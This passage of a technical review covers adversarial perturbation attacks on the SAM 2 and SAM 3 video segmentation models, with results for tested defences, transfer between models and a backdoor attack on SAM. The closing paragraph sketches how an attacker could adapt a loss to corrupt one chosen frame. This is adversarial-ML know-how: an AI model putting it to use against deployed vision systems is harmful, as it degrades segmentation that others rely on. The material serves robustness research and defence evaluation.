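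To settle the question, researchers would need to vary only the perturbed frames and keep the model, videos, mask prompts, loss, budget and number of updates the same. They would perturb the prompted frame, one middle frame, all later frames, and all frames, optimising a separate perturbation for each case. They would also need to score the perturbed and clean frames separately. Gebremedhin and colleagues come closest for a perturbation fitted to each video, and Shen and colleagues for a universal one, but neither group tested a single middle frame.

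The important missing test is an attack on a middle frame, such as frame 14. If a perturbation optimised for that frame can't change its mask, the memory protects the model, as Zhou and colleagues concluded. If the mask changes but is normal again on frame 15, the memory only helps the model recover.

### Defences

Most of the defences researchers have tested are simple changes to the video or the model, and they helped little. Shen and colleagues report that AUV remained effective when they blurred the frames, dropped some frames to lower the frame rate, or pruned the network by setting its smallest weights to zero.

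The UAP-SAM2 and AdvPCS papers similarly report that pruning and image distortions, such as spatter and changes in colour saturation, mainly harmed performance on clean video. In the AdvPCS tests, the strongest distortions reduced SAM 3's clean mIoU from about 70 to 40, while the score under attack stayed below 15.

Re-prompting means giving the model the correct mask again during the video. Shen and colleagues re-prompted at intervals ranging from every second frame to every 25th, and report that AUV remained effective at all of them. The attack apparently continued on the re-prompted frames, so the model combined a correct mask with corrupted image features. The test therefore doesn't show how well re-prompting works after an attack on only the first frame, when the frame supplied with the new mask would be clean.

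Other defences change how the model uses its memory. For SAM 2.1 under AUV, Shen and colleagues randomly removed 25, 50 or 75% of the memory entries on each frame. J&F on DAVIS17 rose from 12.1 to 15.8, 16.4 and 18.2 respectively, compared with 89.0 on clean video. They kept the prompted frame's entry, which AUV corrupts most directly. Three trackers that select their memories more carefully, SAM2Long, DAM4SAM and SAMURAI, scored between 15.8 and 20.7.

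Gebremedhin and colleagues tested two stronger defences and recomputed DistractAttack against each one. Memory weighting multiplies each stored entry by a number between 0.75 and 1.25, depending on the model's confidence when it stored the entry. Robust-SAM uses adversarial training on attacked versions of 5,000 videos, adjusting only the singular values of selected weight matrices. The table shows tracking quality, measured as the average overlap between the predicted and true boxes, from 0 to 1.

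| Defence | Every frame perturbed, 8/255 | First frame perturbed, 4/255 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.420 | 0.076 |
| Memory weighting | 0.476 | 0.101 |
| Robust-SAM | 0.515 | 0.129 |
| Both | 0.532 | 0.133 |

Without an attack, the undefended model scored 0.836. The two defences together recovered 27% of the lost quality when every frame was perturbed, but only about 8% for the first-frame attack. Memory weighting is limited because even the least trusted entry keeps three-quarters of its strength. The comparison also omits the defended models' scores without an attack, so it is unknown whether the defences reduce quality on unattacked video.

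A defence can appear to work because it makes the clean output worse. Wang and colleagues tested a filter that rejects objects whose scores or masks are unstable over time. When they perturbed one frame, the filter reduced the loss in precision on the later frames from 4.0 points to 2.5. But the filter also lowered precision itself, from 47.5 to 31.4 on clean video and from 43.5 to 28.9 on attacked video.

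They also tried combining the results for several wordings of a phrase, but this had the same problem, cutting precision on clean images from 59.4 to 16.6. Retraining the part of SAM 3 that makes the final decisions preserved the clean score but raised the score under attack only from 18.7 to 20.8. When they retrained the attack against this defended model, the new perturbation did less damage than the original, leaving a score of 32.3. An attacker could keep using the original, so 20.8 is the better estimate of robustness.

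### Access to the model and control over the mask

All of these attacks need white-box access to at least one model. Attackers can easily get this access when a system uses the official SAM 2 or SAM 3 weights, which anyone can download.

If the weights are private, the attacker depends on transfer, which worked well between closely related models. The perturbation that Wang and colleagues trained on SAM 3 cut the average precision of SAM 3.1 from 45.8 to 13.7 on still images. When Gebremedhin and colleagues moved first-frame perturbations from DistractAttack between five trackers, tracking quality fell to between 0.076 and 0.192. However, all five use the same SAM2.1-L weights and differ mainly in how they manage memory, so this is a weak test of an attack on an unknown model. Transfer between the four sizes of SAM 2.1 was also effective and is better evidence. AUV has no black-box version,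 and its results on XMem and Cutie come from perturbations trained on those models.

DistractAttack and AUV are recent preprints, so other groups have had little time to check them. Each preprint's team also adapted the competing attacks itself, and an attack can perform worse outside the setting it was tuned for.

None of these attacks, as they stand, lets the attacker draw a particular mask on a particular frame. UAP-SAM2, AUV and AdvPCS are designed to remove the object from as much of the video as possible. For DistractAttack, an empty mask, a displaced mask or a switch to any other object counts as success.

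Related work addresses masks chosen by the attacker, but under other conditions. Gebremedhin and colleagues list targeted mask generation among the existing attacks on the original SAM, which processes still images. *Poisoning the Pixels* (2026) describes a backdoor attack on SAM, in which the attacker interferes with training so that a trigger pattern later changes the mask as the attacker planned. The attack had high success rates on still images, but an attacker who can only alter a video after the model has been trained can't use it.

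To attack one chosen frame in SAM 2, an attacker could replace DistractAttack's mask loss with the single-frame loss given earlier. If the target is frame 14, the penalty would have to cover the frames after it, because SAM 2 stores the false mask in its memory. If clean memories correct errors as quickly as Zhou and colleagues believe, the false mask would be harder to produce on frame 14 but less likely to spread to frame 15.
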